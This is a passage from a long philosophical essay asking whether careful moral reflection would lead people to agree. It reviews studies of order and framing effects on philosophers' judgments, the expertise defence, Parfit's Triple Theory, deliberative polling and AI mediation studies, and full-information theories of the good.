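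Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which philosophers would resist order effects in a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 104 of them professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), each participant rated turning the trolley and either pushing a man into its path or dropping him into its path through a trapdoor.

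Participants rated turning the trolley 3.2 on average (mildly good) when they saw that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it second. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. Ratings of the push and the drop changed by only 0.3 and 0.5 points. Of those who saw turning first, 24% rated turning and pushing as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw pushing first.

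Philosophers were about as susceptible to these effects as the other academics, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. Ethics specialists did no better than other philosophers. With the push and drop versions combined, 26% of the specialists rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The larger shift among specialists could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred of them.

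Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to reflect before answering, by considering arguments for and against their initial position and how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long over the first case, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49. They also distinguished between the two cases more often. But the order of the cases affected their ratings as much as it affected the other participants' ratings. A minute and a half is a short time to think about a case, so the result is better evidence about brief reflection than about the kind philosophers do over years.

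Forty percent of the philosophers said that before the experiment they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the principle behind it. But the order in which they saw the cases affected their judgments no less than it affected other philosophers' judgments. So people can sincerely report a settled opinion, and might give the same survey answer eleven years apart, while their judgments about the cases remain easy to shift.

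Wording had even larger effects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Participants read either how many people would be saved or how many would die. On the first scenario of this kind they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect also showed it.

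David Mandel has suggested that these answers could be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts, who know the numbers are meant to be exact, should then have shown a smaller effect. People who read the phrase Mandel's way should also have given the same answer whether the scenario came first or second, but they didn't.

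Framing can also create agreement. Most philosophers who read about deaths chose the gamble, and most who read about lives saved rejected it. If they had all read the same version, a clear majority would have agreed for no good reason. A shared, unnoticed bias could likewise make people converge on the wrong view.

### How common order effects are

Bourget and Chalmers tested for the trolley effect in the 2020 survey and found it. Among respondents who picked one of the two listed answers, about 77.5% chose to turn the trolley if the survey had already asked them about the footbridge, compared with 89.2% if it hadn't. (Their summary table reverses the two figures, but their text and a more detailed table support this reading.) At these rates, two random respondents would agree about the trolley 65% of the time if the footbridge came first and 81% of the time otherwise.

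The order of the questions had a clear effect only on people who refused to push the man. About 33% of them also refused to turn the trolley if they had answered the footbridge question first, compared with about 17% if they hadn't. Nearly everyone who would push the man would also turn the trolley, whatever the order.

This may explain most of the change in answers to the trolley problem between 2009 and 2020. The 2009 survey didn't ask about the footbridge. In 2020 about half the respondents saw that question before the trolley one, which would lower the overall share choosing to switch by about six points. Among people who answered in both years, the share choosing to switch fell from 92% to 86%, counting only those who chose one of the two answers. Perhaps few of them had changed their minds about the trolley.

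However, order effects this strong seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers chose nine other pairs of related questions, including the footbridge and normative ethics, and tested each pair in both directions. None of the 18 comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They then checked all 9,900 possible comparisons in the survey and found two very strong effects, where one would be expected by chance. One was the trolley effect. The other was that 80% of respondents thought moral judgments express beliefs if they answered that question before one about whether concepts are innate, but only 61% did if they answered it afterwards. The two questions have no obvious connection, so Bourget and Chalmers don't know whether this second effect is real.

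Order effects do not explain well why philosophers split almost evenly between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The effects are strongest in the trolley case, where most philosophers agree whichever question comes first. The survey also found no sign that answering the footbridge question first changed which normative theory people favoured.

Order effects could still change people's theories gradually, because someone using reflective equilibrium might revise a principle to fit a judgment that depended on the order of the cases. An example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. It would explain why one may turn the trolley but not push the man, whose body would stop it. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after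 seeing them in the other.

The 2015 study did not replicate that result. The shares were 59% and 62%, though few participants were in conditions close to the original ones. It did find a change in another principle, about whether harming someone in a direct, personal way is morally different from harming them at a distance. Among philosophers, about 32% of those who had read about the trapdoor said personal harm was the better of the two, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable change. Philosophers may care more about making their principles fit their judgments, which would make them more likely to turn an accidental judgment into a principle. That is a reason to worry about long reflection as well as hasty reflection, although the evidence for it is mixed.

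Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that if the order of cases so easily changes professional philosophers' judgments, those judgments may not be stable enough to build theories on. This conclusion is most convincing for cases like the trolley problem, since philosophers would presumably condemn torturing a child for fun whatever order the cases came in.

### The expertise defence

Before researchers began testing philosophers, most experiments of this kind used university students. Defenders of traditional philosophy could reply that students' mistakes are irrelevant, because philosophers rely on the judgments of other philosophers, whose training protects them from such mistakes. This reply is called the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that it makes two testable claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that they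 are better.

One study used a story by Bernard Williams to test whether people judge their own obligations differently from someone else's. Soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers a visitor called Jim a choice: if he kills one of them himself, the other nineteen go free. Some participants read about Jim, and others read the same story with "you" in his place. Moral theories rarely treat the reader differently from anyone else, so this change shouldn't matter. Among 40 undergraduates, 53% of those who read about Jim thought he would be obliged to shoot, while 19% of those who read the "you" version thought they would be. The pattern reversed among 62 professional philosophers, with 9% saying Jim would be obliged to shoot and 36% saying they would be.

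In a second experiment, 89% of philosophers thought it permissible to turn the trolley themselves, but only 64% thought it permissible for somebody called John to do so. An earlier study of undergraduates had again found the opposite, with 65% thinking it permissible for themselves and 90% for John. The philosophers' intuitions differed from the students' but did not seem any better.

The samples were small, and later work counts against this particular finding. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, ran a larger, preregistered study that tested five ways of framing a case on moral philosophers and lay people. Changing the person in the story made no significant difference to either group, and Horvath and Wiegmann think the original effect probably doesn't exist. Another team had already failed to replicate it.

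Across Horvath and Wiegmann's five cases together, framing affected both lay people and philosophers. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, which will draw the shark towards him and past a fisherman, whom it will kill. Lay people were more willing to say he should do this when the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, while philosophers showed no significant effect. But framing clearly affected the philosophers when Horvath and Wiegmann described a risky choice in terms of lives saved or lost, as in the disease scenario.

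The advantage on the shark case might be a statistical accident. One author conceded this in the comments on their post, because the result would no longer be significant if they corrected for testing several effects, though he expected it to replicate. Even if the advantage is real, Horvath and Wiegmann think it does little to help defenders of expertise, because nobody can tell which biases philosophers resist without testing them one at a time.

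Tobia and colleagues studied philosophers in general, so they allow that only ethicists might be experts on moral cases. The 2015 order experiment is better evidence about ethicists, since it included about a hundred ethics professors and found no advantage for them. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the standard methods of ethics against such results, partly by arguing about what expertise with thought experiments requires. One could also say that philosophers' skill lies in comparing cases, looking for hidden differences and answering objections, which rating a case on a website doesn't test. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found wide agreement among them that they are better than others at analysing moral questions, but less agreement that they are better at judging them.

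Some independent evidence supports philosophers' analytic skill. A common test of reflection uses puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Byrd reports in *One Way To Do Philosophy* that, in a sample of 4,000 people, those with philosophical training did up to three times as well on such tests as those without it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study by Deanna Kuhn, who found that philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

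The evidence is awkward for both sides of the argument about convergence. Philosophers probably reason better than most people, which supports the premise that their reflection has been unusually careful. But they seem no more resistant than other people to some of the influences that distort judgments about cases, and ethical reasoning often starts from those judgments. Two careful people can therefore reason well from unreliable judgments and still reach very different conclusions.

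### Temperament and training

The order and wording of cases vary from one occasion to the next, so someone who considered the same cases many times might notice the influence of order and wording and correct for it. Personality and upbringing stay with a person much longer. If they affect which arguments a person finds convincing, careful thinkers could remain divided for reasons neither side can see.

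Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion was related to judgments about free will even among people with verified expertise in the subject. Yaden and Anderson (2021) gave the 2009 PhilPapers questions to 314 professional philosophers and measured their personality, well-being, life experiences and interest in numbers. They found little or no evidence that personality or demographic traits predict philosophical views. But philosophers with more interest in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to hold anti-realist views about morality.

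Byrd found that philosophers who make more errors on reflection tests tend towards certain views. If some views attract philosophers partly because of reasoning errors, removing the errors should remove some of the disagreement. In later work on philosophers and lay people, published in 2022, he found that better reflection scores were associated with atheism and with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared once he controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality, philosophical training and age. So it is hard to say whether reflection itself pushes people towards particular views or whether the links come from other ways in which reflective people differ.

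The PhilPapers Survey measured how strongly philosophers' backgrounds correlate with their moral views. Its strongest correlation with year of birth was for veganism (0.27), which younger philosophers were more likely to favour. Women were less likely than others to accept eating meat (−0.16) or to turn the trolley (−0.13). Americans were less likely to be consequentialists (−0.13), and specialists in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy were more likely to be virtue ethicists (0.15). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. That share is about 7% for birth year and veganism and 2% or 3% for the others, so none of these traits comes close to determining what a philosopher thinks.

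A correlation between a trait and a view doesn't show that the view is wrong. When a pipe is leaking inside a wall, people with good hearing are more likely to believe that it is, and they are right. An interest in numbers might likewise help people see that five deaths are worse than one, whatever else is at stake. Or it might lead them to ignore things that can't be counted, such as whether somebody has a right not to be pushed off a bridge. The correlation would be the same either way. To tell whether the trait helps or misleads, we would need an independent way of knowing which answer is correct, and we don't have one for moral questions.

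Such correlations should still make people a little less confident. Suppose there is a right answer about consequentialism, and that people who like numbers tend to accept the theory while people who don't tend to reject it. Then one of the two groups tends to be wrong, and neither can tell by introspection whether it is the mistaken one.

The implications for reflective endpoints depend on how the trait works. It might only affect what people choose to study. A mathematically minded student might take a course on utilitarianism because the subject appeals to her, while her friend takes one on Aristotle. In that case, they could read each other's books later and might come to agree. But the trait might instead affect how much weight she gives an argument once she understands it. She might find it obvious that benefits to different people can be added up, while her friend finds the idea repellent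 even after hearing every argument for it. Then they could read everything, make no mistakes of logic or fact, and still reach different endpoints, unless reflection also changed their temperaments. We can't tell from correlations alone which of these is happening. An experiment would have to follow people with different temperaments while they studied the same arguments for a long time.

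## The reply that present reflection is far from ideal

Someone who expects people to converge can accept that philosophers disagree, that some of their disputes are ancient, and that their training doesn't protect them from order effects. They can reply that these facts describe poor reflection, and that what matters is where good reflection would lead. Children may get different answers to the same long division problem, but we don't conclude that they will still disagree as adults.

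Peter van Inwagen holds that a philosophical argument succeeds if it would convince ideal reasoners who began undecided, even with an ideal opponent arguing against it. He doubts that any argument for a positive philosophical thesis succeeds, partly because real philosophers go on disagreeing. David Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that human beings are too far from ideal for their disagreement to show that no such argument succeeds.

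Anyone who replies that present reflection is far from ideal has to say what is wrong with it and why correcting it would lead people to agree. The five main explanations for the apparent disagreement among philosophers are that ethics is young, human minds are too weak for it, people get facts and logic wrong, the profession rewards dissent, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

### Ethics is young

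Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that belief in God had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality. Because open disbelief by a majority was recent, he thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. He said nobody could predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics has, and he thought it "not irrational to have high hopes". According to a piece about *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, he also called non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

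Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts that religion was the obstacle to agreement. Mainstream Western Christianity holds that God's commands coincide with what people can recognise as good by reason, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to take so much of their ethics from Aristotle. Non-believers also disagree with one another about life and death, justice and equality. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey supports him, since most respondents were atheists and they were still split over normative ethics. Plato, Aristotle and Epicurus also disagreed about pleasure without relying on any god's commands.

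Rosen also doubts that people agree more than they used to. Nearly everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, but in the ancient world nearly everyone thought it was justifiable. He considers the change a huge moral improvement, but it isn't an increase in agreement.

Parfit's comparison with mathematics is also less encouraging than it sounds. Chalmers points out that David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems in 1900, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. Mathematicians in 1900 had more than two thousand years of proofs to build on, so ethics could still be at the stage mathematics was at before Euclid. But if we measure a field's age more by the work done in it than by years, ethics is older than Parfit's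 dates suggest, because far more people now do philosophy for a living. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), the long-term growth in professional philosophers' output has not brought convergence on the big questions.

Chalmers does see some movement. If we assume that philosophers have been converging on the truth, he thinks perhaps 10–20% more of them had true beliefs in 2009 than in 1809 about the questions that mattered in 1809. His example in ethics is whether all people are equal, a question on which philosophers converged along with the rest of society. Slow convergence would look like this, but so would philosophers simply absorbing the opinions of their time.

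### Human minds are too weak for it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that the human cortex may be unsuited to philosophy. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, their disagreements are weak evidence about what better reasoners would think.

Van Inwagen and Colin McGinn also think humans are not smart enough to answer the big philosophical questions. Chalmers reports van Inwagen's argument that humans are unlikely to be far above the level of intelligence these questions require, or they would have made more progress, and that it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers isn't convinced, because humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so it may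 be no great coincidence if the same is true of philosophy. He also considers the idea that humans did not evolve to be good at philosophy, and replies that they presumably did not evolve to do abstract mathematics either.

If limited intelligence causes the disagreement, the ablest philosophers should disagree less than the rest. Chalmers's impression is that they disagree about as much. This is weak evidence, because he has no measurements and because the differences in ability between human beings may be too small to matter, just as even the cleverest chimpanzees can't do algebra.

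Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. People could then each run billions of simulations of their own reflection, lasting the equivalent of millions of years apiece. They still don't expect convergence, because people who start with different moral views and prefer different ways of reflecting could move in different directions without making a mistake. People might also choose AI advisors who share their outlook, as politicians now do with human advisors.

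### People get facts and logic wrong

Some moral disagreement comes from factual errors, and some from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "transparent" errors, which people recognise as soon as somebody points them out. For example, a donor who wants to prevent as much blindness as possible may give to a charity that trains guide dogs because she has never compared the costs. If she learns that the same money could pay for many operations that prevent blindness, she will probably change her mind without changing her values.

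Factual error is the most hopeful of the explanations, since we already know how to correct it. It probably applies less to philosophers than to the public. In the footbridge case, philosophers know what will happen if they push the man, but still disagree about whether to do it. Some may privately doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, but that probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Likewise, philosophers who compare imaginary populations know exactly how many people there are and how well off each one is.

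Factual errors probably matter more in the dispute about eating animals, which depends partly on what chickens and fish can feel and on whether one person's purchases affect how many animals farmers raise. Better information on these questions might reduce the disagreement among philosophers.

Removing logical errors may do less to produce agreement, since people can respond to a result like Ng's theorem in different but equally consistent ways. Moral theories would also still have free parameters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two classical utilitarians would need to agree on which kinds of brain, or other physical structure, produce pleasure most efficiently. The facts might settle this once they agreed on what to measure, but might not settle what to measure.

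### The profession rewards dissent

A philosopher who concludes that the standard view is right for the standard reasons will have trouble publishing a paper about it. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, quotes Ward Jones, who thinks that philosophers care more about getting their colleagues' attention than about getting their agreement. She also quotes Nozick, who wrote that he neither asked readers to believe his explanations nor thought it important to believe them himself. If many philosophers share these attitudes, the published literature will make them look more divided than they are.

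This can't be the whole explanation, because answering a survey doesn't earn anyone a publication, and philosophers still divided almost evenly among three normative theories. Chalmers adds that many of the same social pressures affect scientists. He suspects they have more effect in philosophy because its claims are further from any data, which makes it easier to keep resisting a view.

Social pressure can also produce agreement. In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students were partly responsible. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 65% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the distinction,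 and 27% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Without professional pressures, philosophers might disagree less about some questions and more about others.

### The disagreement is smaller than it looks

Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disputes are partly verbal, because the two sides use the same word in different senses, but he doubts that many normative questions are merely verbal. Perhaps a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree less than they suppose because one is asking which acts are forbidden and the other which act would be best. But they can still give opposite advice to a sheriff deciding whether to frame an innocent man.

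Parfit had a more ambitious argument that the disagreement is shallow. In *On What Matters* (2011), which grew out of the lectures that Parfit gave in 2002 as *What We Could Rationally Will*, he argues that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong:

- *Kantian contractualism*, his revision of Kant, holds that everyone ought to follow the principles that everybody could rationally choose as universal laws.
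- T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- *Rule consequentialism* holds that everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best if they were universal laws.

Parfit says that people who hold these theories are climbing the same mountain on different sides, and he calls the combined view the Triple Theory.

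Suppose the tide is about to cover two rocks. Anna is on one and five strangers are on the other, and the lifeboat can reach only one rock in time. Things will go best if lifeboat crews follow the principle of saving the larger number, so rule consequentialists choose that principle.

Kantian contractualists ask which principle all six could rationally choose. The five could rationally choose the principle that saves them. Anna has a strong reason to want to live, but she also has reason to care about five other people. Parfit thinks neither reason is decisive, so she could rationally choose either principle. The five, however, could not rationally choose a principle that saves Anna, because they have reason to want to live and more people would die. So the only principle all six could rationally choose is the one that saves the larger number.

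Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject that principle. Anna has an objection to it, but the other principle would give each of five people an equally strong objection. Scanlon did not let people add their objections together, but Parfit argues that contractualists should.

Parfit claims that this reasoning applies to principles in general. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best, and nobody's personal reasons against them are strong enough to make that choice irrational. Any very different set of principles would be one that somebody could not rationally choose.

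The argument mattered a great deal to Parfit because he thought unresolved disagreement would be a reason to doubt that there are any moral truths. In his reply to Susan Wolf, which Rosen quotes, he says it would be a tragedy if there were no single true morality. The New York Review of Books lists Wolf and Scanlon among the four philosophers whose critical commentaries appear in the book.

The obvious objection is that Parfit altered the theories until they agreed. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) argue in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that the further he departs from the usual versions, the less the theories' agreement counts as evidence that they are correct. McNaughton and Rawling also doubt that his versions fully agree.

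Many Kantians would not recognise the theory that Parfit attributes to them. Morgan (2009) argues that Parfit significantly misrepresents Kant. Rosen thinks that Kant's ethics was not about consent. When Kant says that the victim of a lying promise cannot "agree" to it, he uses a German word for judgments that match, not the word for giving consent. Parfit also rejects Kant's theory of freedom, his belief that happiness is good only when people deserve it, and most of his judgments about particular acts, such as lying. Rosen thinks that the unconditional worth of human beings as moral agents is at the centre of Kant's ethics, and that a theory about what people would choose can't do justice to this or to duties to oneself, which Kant considered the most important of all.

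According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, Kant's different views would matter less if Kantians had to accept Parfit's conclusion on their own terms. Sidgwick tried to meet that standard by deriving utilitarianism from the principles of his opponents, the intuitionists. Parfit instead relies on his own views about what people have reason to do, which Kantians may reject. In the lifeboat example, he has to assume that Anna's reason to save herself isn't decisive. Parfit may have found a good moral theory, but the disagreement between Kantians and consequentialists could still be deep.

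The Triple Theory also leaves out virtue ethics, which had the most support in the 2020 survey, and act consequentialism, the view that one should always do whatever would have the best results. A rule consequentialist will tell the sheriff not to frame the innocent man, because a rule that allowed it would do great harm, but an act consequentialist will tell him to go ahead if nobody will find out. Rosen argues that rule consequentialists who still forbid the act, even after counting the harm it does to the rule, must care about something besides consequences. If so, the disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists reappears within consequentialism.

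Parfit's statement of the Triple Theory also doesn't specify which outcomes are best, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion.

Parfit's argument has not led philosophers to converge so far. Those who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020 were split slightly more evenly among the three main theories in 2020, after his book came out, than in 2009. It may still be too soon to judge, and Parfit may have helped persuade a few philosophers to accept combined views.

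### Better arguments or different methods

Chalmers thinks that philosophical arguments usually fail to produce agreement because opponents can easily reject a premise. Mathematicians and scientists can reach surprising conclusions from axioms and observations that hardly anybody disputes. In philosophy, an argument for a surprising conclusion almost always needs a premise that somebody can deny. In the lifeboat example, an egoist will deny that Anna has any reason to choose a principle under which she drowns.

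Chalmers says the result is "sophisticated disagreement". Each side learns what else it has to accept to keep its view, and the crude versions disappear. Some utilitarians, for example, now follow Mill in recommending ordinary moral rules for daily life. But arguments rarely eliminate a major view, and newer methods such as formal models and experiments on philosophers' judgment have not changed this.

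Chalmers considers seven explanations for why philosophers converge less than scientists do. They include human limits, social pressures, verbal disputes, the possibility that some questions have no true answers, and the tendency of a subject to leave philosophy once people find a decisive way to study it, as physics and psychology did. He thinks all seven may be partly right, but that we still lack an account of what makes philosophical questions so hard for us to agree on.

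Helton's diagnosis is more radical. She imagines two communities of philosophers, both as large and long-lived as you like. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the central questions. They might all believe, for example, that morality is wholly about optimising pleasure, and argue only about which version of that view is best. In the other, philosophers defend almost every possible position, and any consensus collapses when a new generation arrives. Helton finds it obvious that something has gone wrong in the community that agrees, and thinks the other might be ideal.

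A preference for the familiar is a poor explanation of Helton's reaction, since many philosophers find the present disagreement embarrassing and wish it would end. Her reaction also persists when she supposes that the members formed their views freely. Helton admits that some philosophers don't share it, and she asks them to imagine how millions of people could, over centuries, reach stable agreement on these questions for compelling reasons. She can't, even if those people use today's methods with far greater skill. In the debate about what truth is, reflecting on the debate's aims has only produced new positions.

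She concludes that either agreement on the central questions is a sign, at least in some areas of philosophy, that a philosophical community has gone wrong, or present methods are so inadequate that no amount of skill in using them would lead to philosophical knowledge. She calls the second view *philosophical primitivism* and compares our era to the one before science.

If primitivism is true, philosophers' disagreement would not undermine the hope of convergence, because people have been using the wrong tools. But Helton counts reflective equilibrium among those tools. Ten thousand more years of it would not then bring people to an agreed and well-founded view, and nobody can say what a better method would be.

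Her case depends heavily on what people find easy to imagine. Large communities that agreed about how to live have usually had a church or government enforcing the agreement, so we may still suspect coercion even after Helton tells us there isn't any. And few people in 1500 could have imagined how scholars everywhere would come to agree about what matter is made of.

### Deliberation under better conditions

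Researchers cannot create ideal conditions for reflection, but they can improve on ordinary ones and see whether people's views move closer together. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups with moderators, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues describe a 2019 poll in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved much closer to each other on policy.

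Better conditions for reflection don't always bring agreement. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) compared people's preferences before and after several deliberative polls, and found that agreement on the best policy did not generally increase. Agreement about how the options relate to one another did increase. For example, people might come to see energy policies as lying on a single line from cheap to clean, but still prefer different points on it.

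In a Colorado experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had about sixty people discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They put people from liberal Boulder in some groups and people from conservative Colorado Springs in others. Members of each group became more alike in their private opinions, but the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. So discussion can make people agree more with those they talk to and less with everyone else.

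A team at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in Britain (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted several statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the one most likely to win broad support. The members criticised this statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

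Endorsing a joint statement is a form of compromise, since people can do it without changing their minds. But participants also reported their own positions before and after, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. That is roughly the effect of four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question, which would raise the chance that two random people agree only from 50% to 50.3%.

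AI advice might also make people agree simply by influencing them all in the same way. In a 2023 study of 767 Americans, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed participants an argument by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgments tended to follow the argument they had read, and most underestimated its influence. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than the advice in a *New York Times* ethics column. If people trust and use the same systems, their views may become more alike whether or not the advice is good.

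Most of these studies are about public policy rather than moral theory, and the discussions lasted from less than an hour to a few days. They show that well-organised discussion can bring people somewhat closer, particularly on policy, but not that groups with different starting points would reach the same moral view if they kept talking.

### The limit of the reply

If today's reflection is so poor that philosophers would disagree about this much whether or not their views would eventually converge, their disagreement is evidence neither for nor against convergence. Someone who began 50% confident in convergence should stay at 50%.

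A defender of convergence also cannot simply combine the five explanations, because some of them conflict. If human minds are too weak for ethics, it hardly matters that ethics is young, since more centuries of work by the same kind of mind may not help. And if Parfit is right that the best theories already agree, philosophers have done rather well, which counts against the claim that human minds are too weak for ethics.

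Most of the explanations describe obstacles that may be keeping people from agreeing. Removing an obstacle would produce agreement only if something else, such as a moral truth people could recognise or a psychology they share, led them towards the same view. Only Parfit's argument tries to show that something does, and he had to revise the theories and rely on his own account of reasons to make them converge.

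## Whether ideal reflection would reach one result

Suppose people reflected under ideal conditions, with all the relevant facts, as much time as they liked, no mistakes of logic, and no careers that depended on their conclusions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argues that when we talk about reasons in the ordinary way, we assume that such people would end up wanting the same things.

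On Smith's account, if you have a reason to visit your sick uncle, a fully rational version of you would want you, as you actually are, to visit him. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and revises her desires until they form a coherent whole, much as in reflective equilibrium. Suppose you tell a friend that anyone in your position has a reason to visit, and the friend denies it. You seem to contradict each other, but if each of you were only describing what your own fully rational self would want, you could both be right. Smith also thinks that if your ideal desires depended on the desires you happened to start with, they would be arbitrary and have no claim on you. He concludes that there are reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

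Fully rational people could agree on what each person should do even if their tastes differ, because a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. For example, they could agree that wine lovers should order wine and beer lovers should order beer.

Smith accepts that reasons of this kind exist only if rational people would converge, but his argument doesn't show that they would. He is optimistic mainly because moral argument has historically helped to produce agreement about issues such as slavery. But the history is mixed, and force and economic change also played a large part in that agreement.

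Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula is a harder problem for Smith. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer as much as possible, and his beliefs and desires fit together perfectly. He likes causing suffering because he knows exactly how it feels. Smith has to call him irrational, although it's difficult to say what he has got wrong. Smith later argues that any ideal agent must want to help others to have and use their rational capacities, and not to interfere with them. Most of the dispute is about that step. Caligula needs his own rational capacities to get what he wants, but it is unclear why this commits him to caring about anyone else's.

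### Can one person know what every life is like?

More information often improves our desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who stops wanting to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison. In another of his examples, someone wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney.

In these cases, learning one fact corrects one mistake. Ideal reflection requires far more, because someone deciding how people should live would need to understand very different lives well enough to compare them. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) starts with choices such as between a religious life and a secular one. Whichever you choose, you will come to value what belongs to that life, so it's hard to see from what standpoint you could compare the two.

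In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes its example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined obtuseness. To appreciate either life properly, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either life.

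David Sobel made a related objection in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). Descriptions can't fully convey what a life is like, so the adviser would have to live each one. But a monk's life feels different to someone who remembers being a racing driver, so the adviser would have to forget each life before starting the next. At the end all the memories would come back at once, and it's unclear why we should trust the adviser's judgment after that. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel also thinks that the limitations we remove when we imagine an ideal adviser help explain why we can value things as we do. A person with only one life has reason to care about one marriage or one craft in a way that someone with a thousand lives might not.

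Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the objection applies only if full information means everything there is to know. One could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

That change might rescue the adviser, but it makes convergence less likely, because people differ in what they can know. Someone with little empathy could learn all she can about her friends and still not grasp how much her bluntness hurts them.

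Norlin also warns against assuming that fully informed people must see things the same way. One can consistently hold that two such people would each have a different good.

Rosati's other objection is that people might not care what their ideal adviser wants. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations can include ideals about what sort of person to be. If she already wishes she were more empathetic, she has some reason to listen to an adviser who is. But someone without that wish would still have no reason to listen, so on this reply people with different ideals would follow different advisers.

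### Why idealise, and in which way?

Enoch, the realist who thinks disagreement does little damage to realism, raised a different problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were by definition whatever your watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would also be right, and you'd have no reason to replace the battery.

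Enoch thinks that if there are moral facts that don't depend on us, it makes sense to ask what we would believe if we were calm and well informed, because we would then be more likely to get the facts right. But if our attitudes make things valuable, as some theories hold, he thinks it's unclear why the attitudes of a calm, informed person should count for more than the ones people actually have.

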